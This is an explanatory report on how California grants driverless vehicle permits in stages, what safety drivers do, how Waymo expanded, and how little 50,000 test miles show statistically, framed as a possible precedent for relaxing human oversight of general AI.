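# Driverless vehicle permits and the removal of safety drivers as a precedent for relaxing oversight of AI

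## Safety drivers, driverless permits and oversight of AI: the basic ideas

A driverless vehicle permit is a government's permission to run an automated car on public roads with nobody in the driver's seat. California grants it in stages. A company first tests its cars with a safety driver, a trained person who sits behind the wheel, watches the car and can take over immediately. It may then apply to test without a safety driver, and after that to operate outside a test programme. The state can also withdraw permission. In November 2026 it barred the driverless cars of Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, from California's freeways. According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, Waymo responded that it would keep testing there with specialists behind the wheel.

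The permits settle when one kind of machine may act without a human ready to step in, and who decides. Developers and governments face the same question about general AI, meaning systems that can do many kinds of task, such as large language models acting as agents. One argument is that people could relax their oversight of general AI as California relaxed its oversight of cars, in stages and based on evidence. Judging that argument requires a fairly exact understanding of what the safety driver did.

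### What a safety driver does

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues the permits, calls a safety driver an "autonomous vehicle test driver". Under the DMV's *Order to Adopt*, the text of its 2026 testing rules, this person sits in the driver's seat, monitors the road and supervises the automated driving system, the hardware and software that perform the whole task of driving. The test driver must be able to take physical control at any time. The DMV requires more of safety drivers than of ordinary motorists. They need three years with a valid licence, at most one violation point, no fault in a crash that hurt or killed anyone, and ten years without a conviction for driving under the influence. The company must train them to recover from hazardous situations and teach them the limits of its system.

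The safety driver oversees the vehicle but is an employee, contractor or designee of the company that makes it. That company also certifies to the DMV that the driver is competent.

Engadget's *Hands-on (and off) with Mercedes-Benz's upcoming MB.Drive Assist Pro system* describes a test drive that gives some idea of a safety driver's work, although the car had only a driver-assistance feature and the man at the wheel was a reviewer. On a busy California highway, the Mercedes failed to detect a car coming up fast in the left lane and began to move into its path, so the reviewer grabbed the wheel. A correction like that depends on someone who is already watching and within reach of the controls.

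Removing the safety driver removes both this kind of correction and a source of evidence. Each takeover marks a moment when a trained observer thought the system had failed or was about to. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) covers more than 9 million test miles in the year to November 2025 and the occasions when a safety driver took control. A car with no one at the wheel has no such takeovers, so its mistakes come to light in other ways, such as collisions, traffic violations or a vehicle stuck in the road.

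### The driving task and the levels of automation

The safety driver serves as backup for what engineers call the dynamic driving task, or driving task for short. The DMV defines it as everything a driver does in real time in traffic: steering, accelerating and braking, watching for objects and events, recognising and responding to them, planning manoeuvres, and signalling to other people with lights, horn or gestures. It excludes choosing the destination and scheduling the trip.

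No system on the market can do all this everywhere. Each has an operational design domain, the conditions its makers designed it for, such as places, road types, speeds, weather and hours. One example is Drive Pilot, which Mercedes-Benz introduced in the United States in 2023. According to Jacobs in *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now*, its domain was limited to specific highway sections in California and Nevada, in clear daylight, at up to 40 miles per hour.

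The fallback is the response when a fault stops the system from driving reliably or the car leaves its operational design domain. Either a human takes over, or the automated system brings the vehicle to a minimal risk condition by itself. The California DMV's 2018 *Order to Adopt* loosely described a minimal risk condition as a low-risk operating condition. The 2026 definition is tighter and requires a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. Stopping does not remove the risk, and the DMV now has a separate term, "vehicle immobilization", for a driverless car that halts in an active traffic lane and stays there until someone retrieves it or drives it away.

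The fallback also helps distinguish the levels of driving automation, a scale from 0 to 5 that the engineering society SAE International maintains and California's rules cite. SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) assigns levels by the roles the design gives the human and the machine, whether or not they perform them well, so a driver who neglects the road while using cruise control is still the driver.

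| Level | Who performs the driving task | Who performs the fallback | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, partial automation | The human, with sustained help in steering and speed | The human, with or without warning | General Motors' Super Cruise |
| 3, conditional automation | The system, within its domain | The human, when the system requests it | Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot |
| 4, high automation | The system, within its domain | The system | Waymo's robotaxis |
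| 5, full automation | The system, wherever a human could drive | The system | None in service |

California's permit system begins at Level 3, so a Level 2 car needs no permit, however much of the steering it does, because the law still treats the person in the seat as the driver. Barbara Wendling, who chaired the SAE International committee, explained the difference between Levels 2 and 3 in *SAE Revises Levels of Driving Automation* (2021). Super Cruise, a Level 2 feature, does not guarantee a warning when something goes wrong, so a camera checks the driver's face and the feature switches off if the driver stops paying attention.

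At Level 3 the driver may look away from the road but must take over when the system requests it. With Drive Pilot, the driver has ten seconds to do so, according to electrive's *Mercedes pauses Level 3 driving assistance* (2026). Wendling pointed out that it makes no sense to hand over a car during an emergency. A Level 3 system must therefore deal with anything urgent itself before it returns control. It may also be able to pull over on its own, but not always, for example on a bridge without a shoulder.

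This halfway arrangement has not done well. Mercedes released the newest S-Class in the United States without Drive Pilot, and its technology chief describes a plan in Motor1's *Mercedes Was 'Too Early' On Hands-Free Driving* to improve Level 2 and then go straight to Level 4. Mark Fagan, who leads a Harvard programme on autonomous vehicle policy, thinks regulators should keep Level 3 to a minimum. He argues in The Regulatory Review's *The Road Ahead for Autonomous Vehicle Regulation* that Level 4 brings much larger benefits, and that Level 3 requires policymakers to decide when the human must intervene and who is liable after a crash.

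At Level 4, no human has to be ready to drive, though one may still advise the car remotely. Wendling gives the example of a car stuck behind a double-parked vehicle that it can pass only by crossing into the oncoming lane. If a worker in an operations centre steers the car around the vehicle with a joystick, that is remote driving, and SAE classes the car as Level 3. If the worker sends instructions and the car drives itself around, that is remote assistance, and the car counts as Level 4.

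A Level 4 car being tested with a safety driver can look like a Level 2 car, since both have someone at the wheel monitoring the car. California classes the test car by what its makers intend it to do, whether or not someone is monitoring it. The question of removing the safety driver comes up because that role is temporary in a car meant to drive itself, whereas a Level 2 car is designed to always need its driver.

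### How California's rules developed

Companies were testing automated cars in California before the state had any law about them. In *SB 1298* (2012), the California Legislature acknowledged that the state neither prohibited nor specifically regulated the vehicles, and found that companies had operated them safely. Governor Jerry Brown signed the bill that September, and it became section 38750 of the Vehicle Code. According to the book chapter *Autonomous Vehicles*, which gives the DMV's perspective, California had never before written rules for an automotive technology ahead of the federal government.

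The statute, as enacted, separated testing from all other use. To test, a company needed five million dollars of insurance or its equivalent and a driver in the seat who was monitoring the car and able to take over immediately. Any other use needed approval from the DMV, which had to grant it once the company had met the agency's rules and satisfied it that the vehicles were safe. If the car could run with no driver inside, though, the DMV could add requirements or insist on a driver. It also had to notify the Legislature of any application for such a car, and approval could take effect no sooner than 180 days after the company filed. Lawmakers thus made removing the driver a separate decision and gave it to a public agency.

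California's first testing rules took effect on 16 September 2014. Pritchard (2014), in *Self-driving cars now need a permit in California*, reported that the DMV cleared three companies to test 29 vehicles, 25 of them Google's, all with a human behind the wheel. Before then, the agency did not know how many such cars were on the road. Companies now had to report accidents and disengagements, which are times when the system switched off or the human took over in an emergency. Michigan required no special permit, and nobody could say how many cars companies were testing there.

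SB 1298 gave the DMV until January 2015 to write the rules for operation beyond testing, but the agency took three years longer. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Milestones* lists a first draft in December 2015, a formal proposal in March 2017 and two more revisions that autumn. The Office of Administrative Law, which reviews state agencies' regulations, approved the driverless rules on 26 February 2018, and the DMV began to approve applications on 2 April.

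Meanwhile, testing with safety drivers had spread. California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2017) reported 23 manufacturers doing so, and PropertyCasualty360's *California DMV approves driverless testing and public use rules for autonomous vehicles* (2018) put the number of permit holders at 50. By December 2019 there were 65, according to Streetsblog California's *DMV to Allow Testing of Autonomous Light-Duty Trucks on CA Roads* (2019). Only Waymo had permission to test with no driver aboard, more than a year and a half after the state first allowed such testing.

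California's DMV began a thorough rewrite of its autonomous vehicle rules with a public draft in August 2024, and the new rules were approved on 28 April 2026. They opened the roads to automated vehicles of 10,001 pounds and more, chiefly freight trucks (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). They also required a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system does not pose an unreasonable risk. The rules gave police a way to cite companies for their cars' moving violations, and gave the DMV explicit authority to limit the size of a company's fleet or the locations, speeds or weather conditions in which it operates.

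### The two agencies

California's DMV registers vehicles and renews driving licences. Since SB 1298 it has also decided whether an automated vehicle may use public roads and whether a person must sit in the driver's seat. Registering vehicles is unusual preparation for judging software, so the Legislature authorised the DMV to consult the California Highway Patrol, the University of California's Institute of Transportation Studies and other experts when it wrote its rules. Under the 2026 rules, the DMV may also consult outside experts when it reviews a company's safety case.

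A company that wants to carry passengers must also deal with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC). The CPUC began in 1911 as the Railroad Commission. The Governor appoints its five members to six-year terms, and the state Senate confirms them. Stanford University's profile *California Public Utilities Commission* lists passenger transportation companies among the businesses it regulates, along with electricity, gas, water and telecommunications firms. The CPUC came to regulate robotaxis because it already oversaw passenger transport. A 2018 decision dealt with automated passenger service while the business was still young, and, according to a CPUC rulemaking document, a 2020 decision authorised deployment with and without drivers. CPUC's *Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service Programs* requires companies to hold the matching DMV testing permit before joining its pilot programmes,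 so a company cannot use one agency to get round the other. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) notes that the DMV's 2026 rewrite of its rules did not change the CPUC's requirements.

### Forms of human oversight

Human oversight of AI means people's ability to monitor an AI system, approve or block its actions, correct it and shut it down. People can have some of these abilities without the others. For example, a company that lets an AI agent pay its suppliers might be able to monitor every payment but not block one.

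Under approval of each action, the agent prepares a payment and a person must agree before any money moves. This can stop an error before it does harm, but the agent can work no faster than the person can check, and a tired or hurried checker may approve everything. Under live monitoring, the agent pays without asking while a person watches and can interrupt. This is faster, but it works only if the person can recognise a mistake and act before the money has gone. Under a later audit, someone examines the records the following week. An audit can find patterns that no single payment would reveal, and it can lead to better rules, but it comes too late for the payments already made.

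The power to correct or shut down applies to the whole system. The company might change the agent's instructions, have its developer retrain the underlying model, cut off its access to the bank account, or turn it off. Monitoring and audit depend on this power, since finding a fault is of little use if nobody can act on it. People apply all of these controls from outside, and an AI system's own readiness to accept correction is a separate matter.

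A safety driver monitors one car in real time and can correct or stop it. The car brakes and changes lanes without waiting for the driver's approval, and the driver steps in only when something looks wrong. Remote assistance is closer to approval, because the car stops at a difficulty and a human tells it how to proceed. The company and the DMV carry out audits, based partly on the safety driver's takeovers. A safety driver cannot repair the software or take a whole fleet off the road. The company can do both, and the DMV can force a fleet off the road by suspending the permit.

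Removing the safety driver therefore ends one form of oversight, constant monitoring by a person who can act within moments, but leaves audits and the power to shut down in place. California has since strengthened both with its 2026 rules, which require reports of system failures, hard braking and immobilised vehicles, and let the DMV restrict a fleet to conditions it considers safe.

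## How California grants permission in stages

To run driverless cars in California, a company must get the DMV's three permits in order, and the CPUC has its own stages for carrying passengers. The April 2026 rules specify how much testing a company must do at each DMV stage before it can apply for the next.

### The DMV's three permits

The drivered testing permit comes first. Under California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, a company must test its cars in controlled conditions that resemble the roads it plans to use, and judge them safe there, before taking them into traffic. A fee of $3,600 covers up to ten vehicles and twenty safety drivers. The company may give rides to members of the public but may not charge them. The permit lasts two years and is renewable, and according to CPUC's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), it is valid statewide.

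To apply for the driverless testing permit, a company must have driven at least 50,000 miles in autonomous mode on public roads with a safety driver aboard. Those miles must cover the whole operational design domain where it wants to test without one. Ten cars each driving 200 miles a day would reach the threshold in 25 days, but reaching it only entitles the company to apply. The application must also include a safety case and a record of the past year's system failures, collisions and hard braking. The company must certify that the system is Level 4 or 5 and tell local authorities in writing which roads it will use, at what hours and with how many cars. It must also keep its drivered testing permit valid for as long as it tests without drivers.

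The deployment permit requires 50,000 miles with nobody in the driver's seat, except for Level 3 cars, which will always need someone there. Their makers can go straight from testing with a safety driver to deployment. Under the California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, the agency must approve a complete application if it is satisfied from the company's testing that the system does not pose an unreasonable risk of accident, injury or death. For a driverless car, the DMV must also give public notice and then wait 30 days.

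Heavy trucks must cover ten times the distance, or 500,000 miles in each of two testing stages. Their makers may drive up to 400,000 of those miles in other states if they file the same reports California requires for testing in the state. The other 100,000 must be driven in the part of California where the trucks will operate. A maker therefore needs at least a million test miles, a fifth of them in California, before its driverless freight trucks can enter ordinary service.

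| Vehicle | Before driverless testing | Before driverless deployment | Before a change of domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light vehicle | 50,000 miles with a safety driver | 50,000 miles without one | 25,000 miles |
| Low-speed vehicle (up to 25 mph) | 10,000 miles with a safety driver | 10,000 miles without one | 10,000 miles |
| Heavy truck | 500,000 miles with a safety driver, at least 100,000 in California | 500,000 miles without one, at least 100,000 in California | 250,000 miles, at least 50,000 in California |

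A deployment permit stays valid until the company gives it up or the DMV suspends or revokes it. A company that is still testing must ask every two years to continue, but once it has deployed, the DMV needs grounds to intervene.

Few companies reach the later stages. According to Movemnt's *Autonomous vehicles logged 4 million test miles on California roads in 2024*, 31 companies held permits to test with a safety driver, six could test without one, and three had permission to deploy.

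### Changing the operational design domain

Each permit for a driverless car covers only the operational design domain that the company described in its application. In April 2024, for example, the California DMV listed a permit for Nuro, a developer of automated vehicles, that covered just two counties south of San Francisco at speeds of 25 to 35 miles per hour. Nuro's cars could drive in light rain and light to moderate fog. A company applying for deployment must also certify that its cars cannot drive themselves outside their domain.

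A company needs new approval before it does any of the following:

- changes the SAE level at which the vehicle operates
- adds a type of road, such as freeways
- enters a new geographic area
- changes the days or hours of operation
- adds a make or model of vehicle
- raises the maximum speed by more than 15 miles per hour
- removes a restricted condition, such as a ban on driving in heavy fog

For a light vehicle, such a change requires 25,000 miles of testing across the intended domain, half the original figure. If the cars are already deployed, the company may drive those miles with or without a safety driver, but must also update its safety case. A company with a driverless service in one city can therefore extend it to another after testing there only with safety drivers aboard. Truck makers cannot do this, because 50,000 of their 250,000 required miles must be driverless and in the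 part of California where they intend to operate.

A company does not need to apply again for some changes that could affect safety, such as installing a new version of its driving software or putting more cars of an approved model into service in an approved area.

### The CPUC's four programmes

The CPUC built its programmes in two steps. In May 2018, Decision D.18-05-043 created two pilots, one with a safety driver and one without, in which companies can carry passengers in test cars but cannot charge them. In the driverless pilot, passengers must be able to reach a remote operator throughout the ride. In November 2020, Decision D.20-11-046 added two deployment programmes, in which companies may charge fares and let passengers from different parties share a car (CPUC, 2020).

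| Programme | DMV permit required | Safety driver aboard | Fares | Shared rides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drivered pilot | Drivered testing | Yes | No | No |
| Driverless pilot | Driverless testing | No | No | No |
| Drivered deployment | Deployment | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Driverless deployment | Deployment | No | Yes | Yes |

For all four, application guidance from the CPUC (2024) also requires that a representative vehicle have operated on California roads for at least 30 days under the relevant DMV permit before the company can carry passengers. The company also needs a charter-party carrier permit, the kind that limousine firms hold.

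Both driverless programmes require a passenger safety plan, which covers some of what a human driver would handle. The company has to explain how riders will find the right car, contact a person during the trip and get out safely if the car stops somewhere unexpected. It also has to explain what it will do if someone outside the car is hostile, and how its safety measures will work for passengers with disabilities.

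To charge for driverless rides, a company submits an advice letter, a written request that the CPUC adapted from its procedures for utilities. The company's first letter is a "Tier 3" letter, which the commissioners decide by vote. Anyone may protest or respond within 20 days, and the company then has five business days to reply to protests. Staff initially have 30 days to review the letter and can extend the review by up to 300 days. They then publish a draft resolution and take public comments on it for 20 days. The commissioners must wait at least 30 days after the draft's release to consider it.

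Later expansions are faster if they only require a revised passenger safety plan. The company sends a "Tier 2" letter, and staff decide whether the request fits what the commission has already authorised. Objectors may point out errors in the letter or a conflict with the law, but they cannot reopen policies the commission has settled.

A service with a human driver can avoid this sequence. Tesla runs what it calls a "Robotaxi" service in the Bay Area with a person in the driver's seat. Electrek (2026) reported that Tesla holds only the charter-party permit, which does not require the safety reports that Waymo and Zoox must file.

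### Waymo's route to paid driverless rides

Waymo has been through every stage. It began as Google's self-driving project, which received its first California permits, for modified Lexus SUVs, in September 2014, according to *Google's self-driving cars and others get permits to drive in California*. The DMV gave Waymo permission to test without drivers on 30 October 2018. *Waymo fully driverless car permit california dmv* (2018) reported that the company said it would begin on city streets in a limited territory and expand as it gained confidence.

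California allowed passengers later, and at first only with a safety driver. Waymo joined the CPUC's drivered pilot in July 2019. Hawkins reports in *Waymo self driving cars passengers permit california pick up* that the first riders were employees and their guests. In September 2021 the DMV gave Waymo a deployment permit that still required safety drivers, although the company had been allowed to test without them for almost three years. Hawkins reports in *Cruise gets the green light to give driverless rides to passengers* that Waymo's rival Cruise got permission at the same time to carry passengers without drivers.

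In February 2022 Waymo entered the CPUC's drivered deployment programme and could charge for rides with a safety driver. That November, according to the CPUC, it joined the driverless pilot and could give free rides without a safety driver. On 12 December it applied to charge for driverless rides. By then it was approved to operate in San Francisco and part of San Mateo County. Under the CPUC's *Draft Resolution TL-19144*, its cars could operate at any hour, in rain and fog, and on roads with speed limits of up to 65 miles per hour. The commissioners approved the application on 10 August 2023 in a disputed vote, nearly five years after Waymo received its driverless testing permit.

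Waymo then expanded by amendment. Each time, the DMV approved a larger operating domain and CPUC staff approved a revised passenger safety plan. These dates come from CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026).

| Expansion | DMV approval | Application to CPUC | CPUC approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of Los Angeles and more of the San Francisco Peninsula | 11 January 2024 | 19 January 2024 | 1 March 2024 |
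| More of the Peninsula, including San José | 17 March 2025 | 26 March 2025 | 19 May 2025 |
| More of Northern and Southern California, and a new vehicle, the Ojai | 21 November 2025 | 28 January 2026 | 14 August 2026 |

Opponents of the 2024 expansion asked the commissioners to overrule their staff, but the commissioners upheld the approval that June. Under the rules in CPUC's *Phase I Driverless Autonomous Vehicle Deployment Program Advice Letter Status*, an approval stays in effect during such a review, so Waymo did not have to wait for their decision.

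Waymo started taking passengers on freeways in November 2025. The CPUC's chronology lists no separate approval for this, and Waymo's domain had included roads with 65-mile-per-hour limits since at least 2023. So Waymo seems to have largely decided for itself when to take on this harder driving, within the limits its permits set.

The August 2026 approval took longer than the two before it. CPUC staff received 29 letters of support and two protests, from San Diego's transit agency and its taxicab advisory committee. The transit agency feared that stalled cars would block its buses and trolleys, and both objected to the likely effect on taxis. Staff ruled that neither protest had valid grounds, because the DMV was responsible for the cars' safety on the road and the commission had already decided its policy on local control. Electrek reported that the approval covered 18 counties. *Waymo gets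 regulatory approval to scale up robotaxi service across California* (Sinkewicz, 2026) named Sacramento and San Diego as new markets.

Cruise was the only other company to get permission for paid driverless rides in California. The CPUC approved its service on 2 June 2022, more than a year before Waymo's, but the state suspended Cruise's permits in 2023. By August 2026 Waymo was the only company giving paid driverless rides in the state. According to Road to Autonomy's *100% of California's Paid Robotaxi Rides Belong to Waymo* (2026), Zoox was still giving free rides in San Francisco under the pilot programme that August, and Nuro had received its driverless testing permit only in May.

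### How much one stage shows about the next

Granting permission in stages limits the harm a faulty system can do before anyone finds the fault. During drivered testing, a trained person is ready to take the wheel if the system makes a mistake. Once the driver is removed, the domain limits where the car can go. The pilot programmes let a company learn to handle passengers before it can earn more in fares by carrying more of them.

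The stages also leave time to learn from problems. Engadget's *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* (2026) describes how a power cut in December 2025 put out San Francisco's traffic lights and left several Waymo cars stuck in the road. San Diego's transit agency cited the episode in its protest. CPUC staff rejected the protest, but in May 2026 they asked Waymo how it protected riders during major disruptions, and they approved the expansion only after it had answered. Even after Waymo answered, its cars ran out of power in heavy San Francisco traffic on the Fourth of July and had to be towed. The approval came six weeks later.

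These incidents point to a weakness in the sequence, because each new stage changes the conditions under which the company gathered its evidence. If a car freezes during drivered testing, the safety driver can drive it away. The same fault in an empty car can block a lane until help arrives. The DMV counts a vehicle immobilization only when the car is driverless, so even a perfect record of drivered testing cannot show how often empty cars will get stuck. Companies report immobilizations during driverless testing, and the deployment application is the first that must include them. That is a good reason to have a driverless testing stage, and it makes the shortcut for expanding into a new city harder to justify.

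Small tests also may not reveal the problems a large fleet can cause. A handful of test cars may never encounter a citywide power cut or a holiday traffic jam, and if they do, they can block only a few streets. Waymo had been running a paid driverless service for more than two years when the power failed. By Electrek's count, its US fleet had grown to roughly 3,000 vehicles by 2026, but a company does not have to repeat testing when it adds vehicles within an approved area.

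Regulators and companies have argued over how far experience on one kind of road should count on another. The Los Angeles Department of Transportation wanted the CPUC to require another 30 days on the road before passenger service whenever a company made a change such as adding freeways. Waymo replied that the 30 days were meant to give new entrants experience, which a company already carrying passengers had. Commissioner Matthew Baker accepted Waymo's argument in his proposed decision of September 2026. On 3 December, the commissioners unanimously adopted a revised version, which also opened airport trips to all four programmes, according to Teslarati's *Tesla, Zoox, Waymo get clear path for robotaxi airport pickups in California* (2026).

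The DMV's rules take a middle position by requiring a company that adds a new type of road to do more testing, but only half as much as a newcomer. Waymo's record gives some support to Los Angeles's position. The DMV barred its driverless cars from freeways in November 2026, a year after passenger service there began, because of incidents in construction zones. But another 30 days of driving might not have exposed that fault if the cars had encountered few construction zones.

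## What a company must show before the safety driver is removed

The mileage thresholds only determine when a company may apply. To remove the safety driver, the company must also make a case to the DMV that its cars do not pose an "unreasonable risk of accident, death, injury, or exacerbating injury". The company gathers nearly all the evidence itself, and the 2026 rules changed what it must submit.

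### The unreasonable-risk test

The test differs slightly between the two driverless stages. For driverless testing, the company must submit a safety case arguing that its engineering has kept the system from posing an unreasonable risk, and the DMV may refuse the permit if it finds that the cars would pose one. For deployment, the DMV must be satisfied that the cars would not pose an unreasonable risk. The agency can also restrict, suspend or revoke a permit later on the same ground. It can act immediately if it finds an "imminent hazard", meaning a substantial likelihood that someone will be severely hurt before it can finish investigating.

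Inside Global Tech, a blog by the law firm Covington, points out that the rules do not define "unreasonable risk". They set no maximum crash rate and do not say which human driver an automated car should match. The average motorist is a fairly low standard, because the average includes drunk and drowsy drivers. ISO 26262, the main international standard on electronic faults in cars, defines the term as risk that society would judge unacceptable in the context, so the regulator must still make that judgement.

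Philip Koopman, an automated-vehicle safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, doubts that any average could show that a fleet is acceptably safe. In his book *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2022), he argues that a fleet might kill fewer people overall and still be unacceptable, for example if it shifted the danger onto pedestrians or drove in ways that would count as negligence in a human.

The words "exacerbating injury" may have been prompted by the 2023 crash that led to Cruise's suspension, in which a robotaxi hit a woman and then dragged her, but this is an inference. The California DMV does not mention the crash when it explains the wording of the testing rules. In its initial reasons of April 2025, it says that the new wording clarifies the term and brings it closer to the standard that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator,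 uses to investigate defects. But that standard, as the DMV describes it, covers only accident, death and injury, so it does not explain the reference to exacerbating injury. The DMV does name Cruise elsewhere in the document, where it justifies requiring reports of immobilised vehicles partly by citing a federal investigation, begun in December 2022, into Cruise cars stopping in the road.

### The evidence before and after 2026

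Under the 2018 rules, an application for driverless testing consisted largely of certifications and plans. The company certified that its system was Level 4 or 5 and that the car had a communication link to a remote operator. It also listed the conditions in which the car could not drive reliably and wrote a plan for dealing with the police. According to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicles Final Statement of Reasons* (2018), a remote operator had to be available to officers whenever the car was running, and the company had to update the plan at least once a year. The rules set no minimum mileage. The DMV measured how well the cars drove mainly through collision reports and a yearly list of disengagements.

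| Evidence | 2018 rules | 2026 rules |
|---|---|---|
| Takeovers by the safety driver | Yearly report of disengagements | Monthly report, only where the takeover responds to a system failure |
| Hard braking | None | Monthly report during testing |
| Immobilised vehicles | None | Monthly during driverless testing, quarterly after deployment |
| Collisions | Reports to the DMV during testing | Copies of reports to NHTSA, during testing and after deployment |
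| Safety case | None | A comprehensive description with each driverless application |

A system failure is any malfunction, even one that only degrades performance, that stops the automated system from reliably doing its part of the driving. The company must give the time, location and cause of each failure during drivered testing, in language a non-technical person can follow. When it applies for driverless testing, it must also describe everything that contributed to the past year's failures.

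Hard braking is useful evidence because it often means that the car noticed a danger late. California's DMV first proposed to count any braking harder than 0.5 g, half the acceleration of gravity, that cut the car's speed by seven miles per hour within a second. It cited research on human drivers in which a threshold of 0.47 g worked best for identifying those likely to cause problems. Companies objected that sudden braking can be the right response. According to the DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026), the adopted rule counts braking above 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, with a drop in speed of at least 3 metres per second, on roads with limits of 35 miles per hour or more. The braking threshold is about the same as in the first proposal, but the rule excludes streets with lower limits. Robotaxis do much of their driving on such streets, and no report is generated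 when one brakes hard there for no reason.

The reports of immobilised vehicles cover only cars that someone has to retrieve or drive away. If a remote assistant's advice gets a car moving again, the stop does not count, however long it lasted. The California DMV acknowledged that remote assistants resolve many stops this way, so the figures will understate how often the cars needed help.

### Why California dropped disengagement reports

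For a decade, journalists used the DMV's disengagement reports to rank companies by the miles they drove between takeovers. This was a poor comparison because a company could improve its figure by testing on empty suburban roads, or worsen it by telling its safety drivers to take over at the slightest doubt. Companies also counted takeovers differently. Some simulated what would have happened without the takeover and left it out if the car would not have crashed.

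Developers disliked the measure. Kyle Vogt, a co-founder of Cruise, attacked it in a 2020 essay called *The Disengagement Myth*, and Waymo said the same year that the figures gave no relevant insight into its system. Koopman objected that if a company's reputation depends on a low count, its safety drivers have a reason to hesitate to take control, and hesitation during a test can get someone killed.

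In April 2025, the California DMV proposed making disengagement reports monthly, with standard categories, and requiring companies to report a takeover even if a simulation later suggested that it had been unnecessary. The agency said the reports could show what a company's systems had difficulty with and that it would use them in judging applications. A year later, it had abandoned them. The industry was "collectively opposed" to expanding the reports, according to the DMV, and argued that many disengagements happen for routine reasons that have little to do with safety. The agency accepted this argument and now requires reports of system failures instead.

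These arguments are good reasons not to rank companies by disengagements, but weaker reasons to stop collecting the data. Suppose a test car approaches a crossing, wrongly predicts that a pedestrian will wait, and keeps going until the safety driver brakes. No sensor has failed and the software has run as written. The old rules counted this as a disengagement. Under the new rules, the company has to report it only if the wrong prediction counts as a malfunction, and the company is the first to decide whether it does. The DMV can request more information only about incidents it already knows about.

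### What 50,000 miles can show

The California DMV based its 50,000-mile minimum on the testing records of companies that already had driverless permits. It treats the figure as proof of enough experience to apply, and says it will not rely on mileage alone. That is sensible, because 50,000 miles of testing provides very little evidence about serious crashes.

Suppose a car has the same small chance *p* of crashing in every mile, regardless of what happened in earlier miles. Its chance of driving *n* miles without a crash is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, or about e^(−*pn*). To find the highest crash rate compatible with a clean record, statisticians usually use the *p* at which the record would have had a 5% chance of occurring. Setting e^(−*pn*) equal to 0.05 gives *pn* ≈ 3, so the 95% upper bound on the crash rate is about 3/*n*, a result known as the rule of three.

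After 50,000 miles without a crash, the upper bound on the crash rate is 3/50,000, or one crash in about 16,700 miles. Higher rates are implausible, but this record does not rule out lower ones, some of which would be alarming on a public road.

| True crash rate | Chance of 50,000 miles without a crash |
|---|---|
| One in 10,000 miles | 0.7% |
| One in 16,700 miles | 5% |
| One in 50,000 miles | 37% |
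| One in 100,000 miles | 61% |
| One in 500,000 miles | 90% |

A driver who crashes on average once in 500,000 miles has a 90% chance of completing the DMV's minimum of 50,000 test miles without a crash, and a driver who crashes five times as often still has a 61% chance. Someone who initially thought the two equally likely would be only about 60% sure of having the better driver after 50,000 miles without a crash. Showing with 95% confidence that the crash rate is no higher than one in 500,000 miles takes 1.5 million crash-free miles. Ten test cars that each drive 200 miles a day would need more than two years to cover that distance, but only 25 days to reach the DMV's minimum.

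Deaths are much rarer than crashes, so measuring their rate takes far more driving. NHTSA estimated about 1.2 deaths for every 100 million miles driven in the United States in 2024. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive 250 million miles without a death to show that its death rate was no higher than this. If one person died during the testing, the fleet would need about 395 million miles. Driving 50,000 miles without a death would rule out only death rates more than 5,000 times the human rate.

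Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock made this point in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation study. Using the slightly lower death rate of the time, they calculated that 275 million miles of test driving would be needed. That would take a hundred cars, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, about twelve and a half years. They concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test driving alone before putting them into service, and would need other kinds of evidence.

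The calculation also makes assumptions that favour the company. It treats every mile as equally informative, although a mile past a school at closing time tests a car more than a mile of empty road at night. It also assumes that the test miles resemble the car's later driving and that the software stays the same, although developers revise it constantly. The California DMV requires applicants to state which version their cars are running, but it accepts that versions change regularly and calls the entry only "a marker in time". If the latest version has driven just 5,000 of the 50,000 miles, those miles alone rule out only crash rates above about one per 1,700 miles. The earlier miles are still evidence if the changes were small or were improvements, but how much weight to give them is a matter of engineering judgement.

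Safety drivers prevent many crashes, so a clean record reflects both the car and the driver. To judge the system alone, a company has to work out what would have happened if nobody had taken over. Waymo did this in 2020 when it published data on 6.1 million miles of driving with safety drivers in Arizona. Of the 47 collisions and minor contacts it listed, 29 occurred only in simulations that continued the scene after the safety driver took control. Such simulations depend on assumptions about how other people on the road would have behaved, but a company cannot convert takeovers into a crash rate without them.

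The DMV does not require the 50,000 miles to be free of crashes, and it has set no number of system failures or hard stops that would disqualify an applicant. It judges each application as a whole. Even 500,000 crash-free miles, the distance required of trucks, would rule out only crash rates above about one per 167,000 miles. The argument for removing the driver therefore has to rest mostly on something other than mileage.

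### How a safety case works

Industries such as nuclear power, railways and offshore oil used safety cases long before carmakers did. A safety case requires the company that creates a danger to explain in writing why the danger is under control, so that someone else can look for flaws. The company makes a claim, argues that it follows from smaller claims, and supports each of those with evidence.

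Take the kind of situation that got Waymo barred from freeways. A company might claim that its car poses no unreasonable risk when it comes upon roadworks on a freeway. In simplified form, part of its case could look like this:

- **Claim:** the car will not drive into a closed lane.
- **Argument:** it recognises the closure in time to stop or merge, and if it cannot find a safe path it stops before the closure begins.
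- **Evidence:** measurements of the distance at which it recognised closures on a test track and on public freeways, together with braking tests and simulations of unusual layouts.

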